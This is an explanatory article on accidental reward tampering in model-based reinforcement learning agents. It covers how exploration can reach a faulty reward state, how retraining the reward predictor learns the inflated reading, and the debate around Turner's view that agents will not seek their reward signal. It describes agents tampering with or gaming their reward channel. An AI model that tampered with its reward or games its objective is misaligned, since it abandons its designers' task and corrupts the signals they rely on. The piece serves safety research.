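# Accidental reward tampering during exploration, and how retraining the reward predictor can reinforce it

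## How a planning agent learns what is rewarding, and where an accident enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total future reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts as 0.95³, or about 0.86.

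Designers choose the reward to stand for a task, such as cleaning a floor or winning at chess, but the agent has access only to the reward. The observed reward is the number that the agent's reward channel delivers, whether or not it is correct. The intended reward is the number the designers would have wanted the channel to deliver for the same step. In accidental reward tampering, an agent that is trying out actions happens to reach a state where its own behaviour inflates the observed reward above the intended reward. If the agent also learns to predict reward and plans with its predictions, it may learn to predict the inflated reward and later plan to return to that state.

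### The parts of the agent

Model-free agents learn from experience which actions have led to reward. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the state that follows an action, and a reward head, which predicts the observed reward of a state or step. Together, these let it compare courses of action it has never tried. A "head" is a small output network on top of a larger one. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses the term for Dreamer 4, one of a family of agents that practise inside their own world models.

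The reward head is also called the "reward predictor" or "reward model". The second name can be confusing, because *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a network that learns from human feedback and then provides the reward. That network is part of the reward channel, whereas the reward head is part of the agent and predicts what the channel will deliver.

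A planning agent imagines only a limited number of steps ahead. DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), imagines 15. To account for rewards after that, the agent uses a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state. Agents of this type usually train it by temporal-difference learning, in which the target for a state is the reward from the next step or few steps plus the discounted value estimate of the state the agent then reaches. Agents differ in whether they use observed or predicted rewards in this target, which affects how a false reading spreads.

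The planner uses these predictions to choose actions. One common method, model-predictive control, runs candidate action sequences through the world model at every decision, scores them by predicted reward, and executes the first action of a high-scoring one. Dreamer instead plans ahead of time by training a policy on imagined trajectories, then acts from that policy without looking ahead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this kind of training background planning. "Planner" covers both methods here, since both favour whatever the reward head scores highly.

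The agent learns all of this from transitions, each of which records one step of experience as a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. A replay buffer stores past transitions, and training draws batches from it. Many agents retrain while they are still acting, and each round of this retraining is an online update. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), an agent for continuous control tasks such as moving simulated limbs, alternates between updating its model on data from the buffer and collecting new data by planning with the updated model.

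For the reward head, the training signal is simple. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form of the reward loss in TD-MPC-style agents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = \|\hat{r}_t - r_t\|^2$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the head's prediction, $r_t$ is the observed reward, and the difference between them is the prediction error. TD-MPC2 uses a classification loss instead of the squared error, but its target is still the observed reward, so neither loss includes the intended reward.

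### Tampering, gaming and accidents

In practice, the source of reward is often part of the world in which the agent acts, although reinforcement learning theory places it outside. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that for a general-purpose agent, the computer that stores the reward values is part of the agent's environment.

Reward tampering means that the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Leike and colleagues list several places where this could happen: the feedback that trains a reward model, the observation from which that model computes the reward, the code that implements the model, and the machine register that holds the result. Reward gaming exploits a badly specified reward without interfering with that process. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski,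 2026) mentions a block-stacking agent whose reward depends on the height of a block's bottom face. Such an agent may learn to flip the block over instead of stacking it, even though its reward is computed exactly as the designers specified.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between gaming a reward and tampering with it, and notes that a list of states, actions and rewards is not enough to tell which has occurred. The answer depends on which part of the world the designers regard as the reward function, and on what they assumed the agent would leave untouched. The reward head trains on the same numbers in both cases, but the repairs are very different. A gamed reward needs a better rule, while tampering may require hardware and software that the agent cannot disturb.

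Everitt and colleagues mostly analyze deliberate tampering, where interference is an instrumental goal because the agent can cause it and it raises the observed reward. In their example grid world, the agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. Two floor tiles hold the settings of the reward function, and each setting flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. The policy that maximizes observed reward sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

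An agent can also step on a tile without planning to, and this changes the setting just the same. A tampered state is one in which the agent's own actions have pushed the observed reward above the intended reward by interfering with the channel. An accident, here, is a first visit to a tampered state that the agent did not plan for the sake of that state's reward.

Accidents matter most for agents that must learn from experience what is rewarding. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* discusses agents whose defining feature is that they cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical situations and learn about it only by seeing it in action. Such an agent plans using its own predictions of reward, so it has no reason to seek out a reward reading it has never seen, however large. An unexpected reward changes those predictions and therefore what the agent pursues.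 The essay does not treat a drive towards the reward signal itself as inevitable, because that depends partly on what else the agent credits for the unexpected reward.

### A corridor with a faulty cell

In a small example, a robot works in a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. At each step it can go left, go right, stay or clean. Cleaning in cell 0 gives an observed and intended reward of 1 per step. In cell 3, the robot triggers a fault in the reward channel, so every step it begins there has an observed reward of 10, whatever action it takes, but an intended reward of 0. All other rewards are 0. The discount factor is 0.95, and the reward head at first predicts 0 for cell 3.

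The move from cell 2 into cell 3 begins in cell 2, so its reward is 0. The first false reading comes one step later, even if the robot turns straight back.

### From a visit to a goal

Four things have to happen before an accident in cell 3 can become something the robot pursues.

1. The agent visits the tampered state. Exploration has to take it there, and environments differ a great deal in how easily that happens. In the grid worlds of Opryshko and colleagues, undirected exploration quickly found the exploits. In their simulated robot tasks random actions were unlikely to: one of these hides a button that pays a one-time 50, but only after the arm has spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region.
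2. The agent stores the inflated reading. For the corridor robot this means that a transition such as "cell 3, stay, 10, cell 3" enters the replay buffer. A filter could throw it out first. Some agents also keep no record of their own experience. Dreamer 4, as published, learns from a fixed dataset and has no online update at all.
3. The agent retrains the reward head on that reading. Training has to draw the transition from the buffer, and the update has to move the prediction. Neither is guaranteed; Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, found that the reward head of DreamerV3 missed many rare rewards.
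4. The agent plans with the new head. The world model needs a route to cell 3, the planner has to look far enough ahead to see the payoff (or have a value function that already reflects it), and the discounted gain has to beat the alternatives.

If any of these four conditions fails, the accident does not lead to deliberate tampering, at least by this route. Anyone assessing a particular agent therefore has to check all four with that agent's own settings, because an engineer can predict very little about what the robot will do next from knowing only that it once stood in cell 3.

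If all four succeed, the process can reinforce itself. The robot now goes to cell 3 on purpose, and each step there adds another reading of 10 to the buffer, so the next round of retraining has more false data to learn from. The reward head's prediction error, the usual measure of its quality, falls as its output approaches 10, because the channel delivers 10. A drop in reward loss is therefore no evidence that the agent has learned the right thing.

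Opryshko and colleagues define a policy update as inducing reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the observed reward and lowers it under the intended one. The update at the end of this process, which makes the robot stop cleaning cell 0 and stand in cell 3 instead, meets both conditions.

In their experiments, the standard algorithms DDQN and TD3, run without a safeguard, hacked the reward in the four grid worlds and also in the three robot tasks, where random exploration was unlikely to find the exploit. Both algorithms are model-free, so they learn values directly from observed rewards and never plan with a reward head. The results are therefore good evidence that storing and learning from false readings is dangerous, but only indirect evidence about planning with those readings.

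### Where observed rewards enter in Dreamer, TD-MPC and MuZero

All three designs train their reward heads on observed rewards. Their value functions differ, so a false reading can enter in more than one way.

In DreamerV2, the value function, or critic, learns from imagined trajectories. Its targets combine the reward head's predictions with the critic's own estimates for later states, so an observed reward of 10 can enter these targets only after the reward head has learned to predict it. Lee and colleagues likewise say that the critic in the 2023 version of DreamerV3 gets its training signal exclusively through the reward model. Dreamer 4 also trains its value head on predicted rewards alone.

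The version of DreamerV3 published in *Nature* is an exception. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) apply the critic's loss to imagined trajectories with weight 1 and to trajectories from the replay buffer with weight 0.3, using the stored rewards for the replay trajectories. They added the replay loss to improve value estimates where rewards are hard to predict. It also lets a false reading affect the critic directly, though with less weight, so whether this can happen depends on the version of Dreamer.

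TD-MPC2 has the direct path by design. Hansen and colleagues train the value function towards the target

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma \bar{Q}(z'_t, p(z'_t)),$$

where $r_t$ is the observed reward from the buffer, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $z'_t$ the internal representation of the next state, $p$ a policy that proposes an action there, and $\bar{Q}$ a slowly updated copy of the value function. At decision time the planner adds up the reward head's predictions over a short horizon and puts a value estimate on the end. A single inflated transition can therefore raise a plan's score twice over, through the predicted rewards along the way and through the value at the end.

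MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without knowing their rules, works on similar lines with a different planner, a tree search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, set its reward targets equal to the observed rewards. In Atari its value targets sum the observed rewards over several steps and then add a discounted value from the search:

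$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

The $u$ terms are observed rewards and $\nu$ is the search value. The search uses predicted rewards, so a corrupted reward head also distorts the value targets through $\nu$.

These differences affect what has to be repaired. In DreamerV2, correcting the reward head removes the source of the error, and further training in imagination should then lower the critic's estimates. In TD-MPC2 or MuZero, the value function keeps learning from any false readings left in the buffer, so the planner may still favour cell 3 after the reward head predicts 0 again.

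Other agents have no reward head to corrupt, because they can query the reward function directly. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, was given the rules of its games. Agents that plan with the current reward function, a remedy Everitt and colleagues analyse, also score imagined futures with the function itself. Direct access removes the risk of retraining a reward head on false rewards, but the false signal can still enter through the robot's sensors. In that case, the world model may learn to predict the false observation, and a sound reward function will then give that observation a high score.

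## How likely exploration is to reach a tampered state

An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest might never discover a better one, so reinforcement learning agents also explore. The most common simple method is ε-greedy exploration. At each step the agent takes its highest-rated ("greedy") action with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks one of its actions at random. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, give the probability of any particular sequence of $k$ exploratory actions as

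$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)^k,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. If a tampered state lies $k$ specific wrong actions away from the agent's usual behaviour, the same formula gives a rough chance of an accident on each attempt.

### Random exploration in the corridor

Suppose the robot has already learned to clean cell 0 and explores with ε = 0.1. It has four actions, so it makes a random move to the right with probability 0.025 per step. It needs three of these in a row to reach cell 3, and 0.025³ is one in 64,000. If every step counts as a new attempt, the chance of at least one accident in 100,000 steps is

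$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{64{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.79.$$

Each additional cell between the robot and the fault divides the chance of an accident per attempt by 40. The table gives the chance of at least one accident in 100,000 steps for other distances and exploration rates.

| Wrong actions needed in a row | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
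| 3 | 18% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 4% | 46% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

The formula counts only the direct route, but the robot could also take a detour, such as going right, staying a step, and then going right twice more. If its greedy action in cells 1 and 2 is to go back left, an exact calculation that includes all such detours gives an average of 57,840 steps to the first accident and about an 82% chance of one within 100,000 steps. The formula therefore slightly understates the risk here, but not by enough to matter.

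The exploration schedule matters much more. Many agents begin with purely random actions (ε = 1) to fill the replay buffer. A robot that starts in cell 0 and acts this way takes 24 steps on average to reach cell 3, so the accident will probably happen before it has learned to clean anything. Parallel training also shortens the wait, because twenty copies of the corridor feeding one buffer collect 100,000 steps after 5,000 steps each.

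The number $k$ also depends on what counts as one action. In *REALab*, a DeepMind report on a simulation platform for studying tampering, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn against assuming that only rare, specific action sequences can corrupt a reward channel. If an agent issues high-level commands to a lower-level controller, one command can set off a long series of movements. A corridor robot that has the command "go to the far end" is one wrong action from the fault instead of three.

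Repeating actions has a similar effect. Dabney and colleagues propose a variant of ε-greedy in which the agent, when it explores, picks a random action and repeats it for $n$ steps, where $n$ is drawn with probability proportional to $1/n^2$. About 24% of repeats last three steps or more. Each time the corridor robot chooses an action in cell 0, its chance of starting an unbroken run to cell 3 is therefore 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.24, or about one in 167, with ε unchanged. Dabney and colleagues designed the method to reach distant states sooner, and it did so in all four of their small test environments.

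In larger environments, ordinary random exploration stays close to the agent's usual behaviour. Dabney and colleagues mapped how long an ε-greedy agent took to first visit each square of an open grid when its greedy policy walked straight down the middle. With ε at 0.5 or less, the agent was very unlikely to leave a narrow band around that path. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) notes that the time needed to explore an environment this way can grow exponentially with its number of states. The same is true of Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value. Distance from the agent's usual path is therefore a better guide to the risk than the size of the environment. The hidden button in the robot-arm task is an example of a fault far from that path.

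### Faster routes to the fault

Some agents receive an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes one such method, random network distillation, in which a network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed random network on the states the agent visits. The agent gets a bonus proportional to the prediction error, which is high in unfamiliar states. Agents trained this way sometimes found all 24 rooms of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards.

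A bonus of this kind makes the (ε/|A|)^k estimate useless. Suppose the robot's planner adds a bonus for cells the robot has never entered, and the world model already predicts correctly what "go right" does. If the bonus outweighs a few lost steps of cleaning, the robot walks to cell 3 in three moves because it hasn't been there before. This is still an accident, because the robot went there for the novelty bonus and predicted no reward from the channel. The bonus fades as the cell becomes familiar, but by then the buffer may contain several readings of 10.

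Dropping the bonus may barely hurt performance when the task is easy to explore. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues report that such bonuses often help greatly on hard exploration tasks but can distract the agent on easy ones. Dabney and colleagues found that adding one such bonus, random network distillation, to the R2D2 agent lowered its median score on 57 Atari games from 16.4 to 11.1 times the human level, although the bonus often helped on the games that are hardest to explore.

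The agent may also reach a tampered state by doing its task. In REALab, the agent receives its reward through "registers", physical blocks in a simulated 3D world whose positions encode a number, so pushing a block changes the number. Kumar and colleagues argue that accidental tampering becomes hard to avoid when the agent must handle parts of the reward mechanism to do its task. They suggest the distance between the registers and the task objects as one measure of this difficulty. By the same reasoning, an agent whose task is to talk to its human supervisor has more opportunities to influence that supervisor's feedback than one that moves boxes.

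One of the agents they describe shows the effect. It received advice through a register on how good each action was, and it maximized that advice one step at a time. When it was far from the registers, it collected apples as intended. It tampered mostly when collecting apples had brought it right beside a register, and then it picked up the block and carried it off. In the corridor, the equivalent would be a patch of dirt in cell 2. A robot that spends its time cleaning there needs only one random move to the right to reach the tampered state, and it has a one in 40 chance of making that move at every step.

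Random starting states are a third route to a tampered state, and they are easy to overlook because designers often add them to improve training. If each episode begins in a randomly chosen cell, a quarter of episodes begin in cell 3, and the chance that ten episodes all start elsewhere is under 6%. The robot's presence in cell 3 triggers the fault even when the designers put it there.

### Turner's case that real agents will not get there

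The estimates so far assume that the agent does not choose how it explores. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that capable agents will not explore this way, and that reward tampering is therefore less likely than many researchers assume.

Convergence theorems state conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to find the policy with the highest reward. Turner says that if those conditions held in real life, a learning algorithm could force a person to become a drug addict. The large reward from cocaine would spread backwards through the person's value estimates until the person travelled across the world for the drug. This does not happen because the theorems require the learner to try every action, and people do not. Turner argues that an agent that did so would soon destroy itself, so nobody will build general-purpose agents that explore this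 way. General-purpose agents will therefore not exhaustively explore ways to seize their reward signal.

Theoretical work supports the premise. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually learns to act optimally in every environment of some class. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such an agent has to explore every trap, since any trap might contain hidden treasure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, unless the environment offers a way to approach the maximum possible value, an agent with a strong version of this property eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become impossible.

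Turner's argument also covers agents that understand their own training. He imagines an agent that people have rewarded for putting away trash and that now considers pressing its own reward button. It can predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, leading it to press the button later instead of putting away trash. That outcome is bad by the agent's present goal, so it leaves the button alone. People who avoid addictive drugs reason in much the same way.

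Turner accepts that if an agent hits the button by accident while exploring early in training, this would make another press more likely. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can model what pressing it would do, and he compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

In a note from September 2023, he also limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned reward. In a footnote, he expects to reach similar conclusions about model-based agents, except for AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches over all possible futures for the highest reward. He suspects that the important factor is how much of an agent's computation goes into search while it is acting, so his argument applies least to agents that work mostly by searching over predicted rewards.

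In 2025 Turner corrected another part of the essay, where he had seen no particular reason for an agent to think about reward early in training. He now says he had not realized that pretraining on text would make such thoughts possible, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. An agent built on a language model may already have read about reward channels and how people tamper with them, in which case counting random actions gives little idea of how soon it will try something similar.

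### Does the argument apply to an agent with a reward head?

The claim that agents do not try everything applies to large environments. The corridor has four cells and four actions, so there are only sixteen combinations, and ε-greedy exploration will try them all. Dabney and colleagues list as one of the method's strengths that every sequence of actions stays possible, however improbable. Many laboratory environments, and some industrial ones, are closer in size to the corridor than to the world in Turner's drug example.

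To avoid the button deliberately, the agent must also foresee its own retraining, which standard planners do not model. The corridor robot's world model predicts the next cell, not how the next update will change the reward head, and the planner scores every imagined step with the current reward head. The robot therefore does not represent the danger that visiting cell 3 would change its reward predictions.

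Even a planner that did foresee this could not fully protect itself, because ε-greedy exploration overrides the plan with random actions, at a rate that does not depend on anything the agent has learned. To act on its foresight, the agent would need some control over when and where it explores. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can model the button's effects. This type of agent will never model such effects, so its designers have to keep the fault out of reach permanently or repair it.

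If a planner could forecast its own retraining, the outcome would depend on how it scored the forecast. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the earlier essay on model-based agents and wireheading, defends a version of Turner's view in the comments. He argues that an agent with the foresight not to drop an anvil on its own head can also decide not to try cocaine, and so may keep its original goal because it doesn't explore everything. Under the present reward head in the corridor example, cleaning forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 and standing in cell 3 forever is worth 0, so a robot that used that head to judge its future behavior would avoid cell 3.

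Jacob Cannell disagrees, replying to an example in which an agent likes raspberries but would get more reward from a blueberry. He says an agent that can predict the effects of its own updates must already be model-based, so it would also predict the higher reward and take the blueberry. He would expect EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, to do this. By this reasoning, the robot would predict a reading of 10 at every step in cell 3, for a total of 200, and go there. Turner answers that people recognized vices as traps long before they knew anything about reward circuits, although he is unsure when an agent would avoid such a trap.

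Cannell's objection is incomplete for a first visit, because the reward head still predicts 0 for cell 3 and the robot has no predicted reward to pursue there. The objection becomes serious if the head generalizes from similar states or the agent has another source of information about the channel, and it is strongest after the accident.

### Agents that explore creatively

Several commenters think Turner underestimates exploration. Daniel Filan points out that complicated environments reward the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, so training should strengthen that habit, which would push agents towards high-reward behaviour in any state they know how to reach. Turner suspects that the habit would become more selective over time and exclude experiments that would obviously change the agent's goals, but he is not very confident that this carries over from people to AI.

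Oliver Sourbut expects the most capable agents to be model-based and to explore creatively, because random trial and error works poorly when rewards are sparse. He thinks such agents will more easily make exploratory leaps, perhaps including tampering. He accepts that simple policy-gradient methods cannot reinforce an action the agent has never tried, except as a side effect of generalization, but adds that much of the purpose of a reinforcement learning algorithm is to explore enough.

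Charlie Steiner proposed an experiment that could settle part of this question. An agent in a grid world has an easy task near its starting point. Later, in a distant part of the grid, an automatic system sets a row of buttons whose pattern determines the reward. In 99% of cases the pattern matches how well the agent did the task, and otherwise it is random. An agent that learned to set the buttons itself could also collect the reward in the remaining 1% of cases.

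If wrong settings are heavily penalized, Steiner expects an agent trained purely by gradient descent to learn the task and never touch the buttons, but he expects a sizeable fraction of model-based agents like EfficientZero to learn to manipulate them. He thinks Agent57 would be even better at this. DeepMind (2020) developed Agent57 to master the Atari games on which earlier agents had consistently failed, two of which require extensive exploration. Steiner thinks the changes that let an agent beat Montezuma's Revenge are very similar to those that make it behave as if reward were its goal.

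These are predictions for a bet, and Turner says they roughly match his own. He argues that if the button is far away and the agent does not find it early, the agent will not be keen to press it by the time it understands what the button does. Steiner answers that Agent57 or a successor would press it anyway once it had worked out how. Turner had not looked into Agent57 in particular, but he doubts that it optimizes reward in that sense. If Turner is right, keeping the button out of reach early in training also protects the agent later, whereas on Steiner's view it only delays the first press, at least for agents built to explore well.

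Paul Christiano thinks incomplete exploration could leave an agent pursuing the task rather than reward, but only if the two match perfectly in practice. An agent can avoid a single faulty cell, but if the reward is slightly wrong everywhere, it has no safe region to stay in. The corridor is a favourable case for avoidance because it has one large fault in one known place.

Model-free agents can also learn to search for reward by themselves, so Turner's argument does not show that they are safe, even though it was written for them. An answer in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes two networks, both trained with model-free methods, that choose between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network learns "left" and keeps choosing left after the levers swap. A recurrent network, which carries a memory of recent rewards, can learn to switch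 after about five failures with no further training.

### What to measure before training starts

If the designers know or suspect where a fault is, they can count the wrong actions that separate it from the agent's usual path, its starting states and its task goals. The smallest count matters most. They should count in the agent's own actions, including any high-level commands and repeats. The number of steps should include the random warm-up and all parallel copies.

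Simulation is more reliable than the formula for anything more complicated than a corridor, and the formula doesn't work for robots with continuous actions because they have no finite number of actions |A|. The designers can run the exploration method with learning switched off and record when the agent first visits each region, as Dabney and colleagues did for their grids. The cover time summarizes exploration in a single number, which they define as the number of steps needed to visit every state and action pair at least once with probability one half. Any novelty bonus has to stay on during this test, and its own predictor has to keep learning, or the bonus will never fade.

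Corruption of the reward channel also needs to be measured. Kumar and colleagues compare the value written to a register with the value the agent later reads from it. They recommend doing the same for a baseline agent, because random exploration can corrupt a register even when the agent has no incentive to tamper. A run with learning switched off can serve as that baseline. If corruption is more frequent once learning is on, that would suggest the agent has begun to seek it out. Comparing written and read values doesn't detect faults that occur before the value is written, such as a sensor fault.

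A test run without an accident can be weak evidence that exploration is safe. If the accident rate is one in 64,000 steps, the corridor robot has a 21% chance of completing 100,000 steps without entering cell 3. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the designers would need about 192,000 steps without an accident, and they would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the exploration settings.

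## What the reward predictor learns from one inflated reading

Suppose the corridor robot has entered cell 3 by accident and the replay buffer holds one transition with an observed reward of 10. How far retraining moves the reward head's prediction depends mainly on the loss function and on how well the head distinguishes cell 3 from other states.

### What an extreme target does to the prediction

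In the simplest case, the head stores a separate number for each cell, and the number for cell 3 starts at 0. Under squared error the gradient is proportional to the prediction error, so each training pass over the reading closes a fixed fraction of the gap. With a step size of 0.1 (which absorbs the factor of 2 from the derivative), the prediction after $m$ passes is

$$\hat{r}_m = 10\,(1 - 0.9^m).$$

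This gives a predicted reward of 1.0 after one pass, 1.9 after two, 6.5 after ten and 9.9 after 44. The agent's replay settings determine how soon those passes happen.

Squared error magnifies the effect of extreme readings. An error of 10 adds 100 to the loss, as much as a hundred errors of 1. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so the large gradient from one extreme reading can also disturb its predictions for other states. Hafner and colleagues warn in their *Nature* paper on DreamerV3 that training on large targets with a squared loss can diverge.

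Robust losses limit this effect. The gradient of absolute error (L1) has the same size however large the error is. The Huber loss behaves like squared error for small errors and like absolute error beyond a threshold. With L1 and the same step size, the prediction for cell 3 rises by 0.1 per pass and reaches 10 after 100 passes. The loss doesn't prevent this, because it discounts only readings that conflict with most of the others for the same state, and every reading from cell 3 is 10. Robust losses also slow the learning of genuine large rewards, and Hafner and colleagues rejected both L1 and Huber because learning stagnated.

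Recent versions of Dreamer treat reward prediction as classification. The head assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values, called bins, and its prediction is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. The bins are close together near zero and exponentially further apart for large rewards. Training splits each target between the two nearest bins, which is why the method is called "two-hot". If neighbouring bins were at 6.4 and 19.1, for example, a reading of 10 would be split 72% to the lower bin and 28% to the upper one, which averages to 10.

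The gradient of this loss depends on the probabilities, not on the bin values, so a reading of 10,000 doesn't produce a larger gradient than a reading of 10. DreamerV3 also clips any gradient that exceeds 30% of the size of the weights it would change. Both measures stabilize training, but neither changes the prediction that minimizes the loss, which is still 10 for a separate cell 3 entry.

A reward head that assigns probabilities to bins can change how quickly the prediction rises. For example, a two-bin head might start with 99% of its probability on 0 and 1% on 10, with a step size of 0.1 on the raw scores behind the probabilities. The first pass raises its prediction only from 0.10 to 0.12, and the prediction passes 5 after 28 passes, compared with 7 under squared error. A head that has firmly learned "no reward here" changes slowly at first and then quickly. Real optimizers rescale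 their steps, so these counts only illustrate the pattern.

### When cell 3 looks like other cells

A real reward head has no separate entry for each state. It computes its prediction from features of the state, and if two states have the same features, they get the same prediction. Suppose the head cannot tell cell 3 from $n - 1$ ordinary states whose observed reward is 0, and that training draws all $n$ equally often. Under squared error it settles on the single value $p$ that minimizes

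$$(10 - p)^2 + (n - 1)\,p^2,$$

which is $p = 10/n$. The two-hot head of DreamerV3 settles on the same value, because it averages the bin values directly.

*Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose reward head also uses exponentially spaced bins but takes the average on a logarithmic scale before converting it back into a reward. This lowers the shared prediction to about $11^{1/n} - 1$. The table compares the values the different heads settle on.

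| States that look alike, including cell 3 | Squared error or two-hot | Simulus | Huber, threshold 1 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

When $n$ is large, the accident barely changes the predictions. This can give designers false confidence, because the inflated reading is still in the buffer. If $k$ of $N$ equally weighted samples from these look-alike states have a reading of 10, the squared-error prediction is $10k/N$, so it rises with every further accident. The prediction for cell 3 can also jump without a new accident if the network later learns a feature that distinguishes cell 3 from the others.

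When $n$ is small, ordinary states begin to look rewarding. If cells 1, 2 and 3 look alike, a squared-error head predicts 3.3 for each of them, more than the robot gets per step for cleaning cell 0. The robot may then stop cleaning and stand in cell 1 or 2, where it collects readings of 0 that gradually correct the prediction. But waiting in cell 2 makes another accident much more likely, which would push the prediction back up.

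Averaging helps against ordinary noise. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum, 2026) shows that reward errors with a mean of zero leave the gradient of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, correct on average. The errors add some variance, which shrinks as the agent imagines more trajectories. But the error in cell 3 is always +10, so extra readings from there reinforce the false value.

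### The rewards that DreamerV3 missed

A reward head can also miss a rare reading altogether, as Lee and colleagues found with DreamerV3 in 2023.

They suspected that the loss itself favours predictions near 0. Suppose a reward of 10 arrives at one step and the head predicts it one step late. The squared error is 100 at the step it missed and another 100 at the step where it predicted a reward that did not come. If the head predicts 0 throughout, the total is only 100. Predicting near 0 is therefore safer when the exact moment of the reward is hard to determine from the camera image.

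They studied four tasks with rare rewards:

- In RoboDesk, a robot arm had to complete three tasks in order. It got up to about 10 per step for progress and 300 for each completed task. The head did not reliably detect completion of the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first.
- In Hand, a simulated robot hand had to turn a block to a series of orientations, with 300 for each.
- In Earthmoving, a wheel loader had to drop rocks into a dump truck. The head missed the rewards for successful dumping, and the agent often dropped the rocks outside the truck.
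- In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the agent got 1 the first time it reached each of 22 achievements. The head missed most of these rewards even though the game is deterministic and fully visible to the agent.

DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring time steps before the episode enters the buffer, keeping the total the same. A prediction that is a few steps off then produces only a small error. Smoothing clearly improved scores in RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, but made little difference on standard benchmarks where rewards were already easy to predict. It also helped two other agents, TD-MPC and MBPO, on the Hand task.

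Lee and colleagues also tested other explanations on RoboDesk. In one experiment, they required half of the training sequences to contain a rare reward. This oversampling improved on plain DreamerV3, but the agent learned more slowly than with smoothing, so scarcity of examples was only part of the problem. A larger reward head made almost no difference. Switching the loss between L1, squared error and two-hot did not solve the problem either, and L1 made performance much worse.

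Crafter was the exception because the two symmetric forms of smoothing lowered the game score, even though smoothing improved the head's detection rate for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents ever reached. Lee and colleagues suspected false positives (predicted rewards where none existed), because symmetric smoothing requires the head to anticipate rewards that have not yet arrived. To check, they compared three versions of one smoothing method. The version that used only past rewards scored best, and the one that used only future rewards scored worst.

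This weakness is not a reliable defence against accidents. A one-step glitch that looks like normal operation might well go unlearned, but the corridor fault gives 10 on every step that begins in cell 3, so a robot that can read its cell number can easily tell when the fault will occur.

The remedies affect false rewards too. Oversampling sequences with large rewards would also oversample the accident. Smoothing would lower the false reward's peak but spread it to other cells. With Lee and colleagues' Gaussian setting, a single reading of 10 becomes about 1.3 at its peak, and the rest goes to the steps before and after, when the robot was probably in cell 2 or cell 1.

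### Reward heads in 2025 and 2026

Designers of newer agents still take special measures to handle rare rewards. Dreamer 4 keeps the two-hot head and trains it to predict the current reward and rewards up to eight steps ahead. Hafner and colleagues draw half of the training sequences from recordings in which the player accomplished one of the agent's tasks, to strengthen an otherwise rare signal. They train the world model to predict future states only on the other half, because the selected recordings would make those predictions too optimistic.

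Several other agents use some form of rebalancing:

- *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) reports that its world model took longer to learn from rare instances. Its designers weight the loss for each class by the inverse square root of the class's frequency. Under such a rule, a class that makes up one in 10,000 samples gets about 100 times the weight of a class that makes up nearly all of them.
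- *WMPO* (2025), a method for training robot policies inside a world model, uses a separate classifier to judge whether an imagined attempt succeeded. Each of the classifier's training batches contains a balanced number of successes and failures.
- *WoVR* (2026), another robot method, has a version that predicts how far a task has progressed, and its designers rebalance the training data across progress levels.

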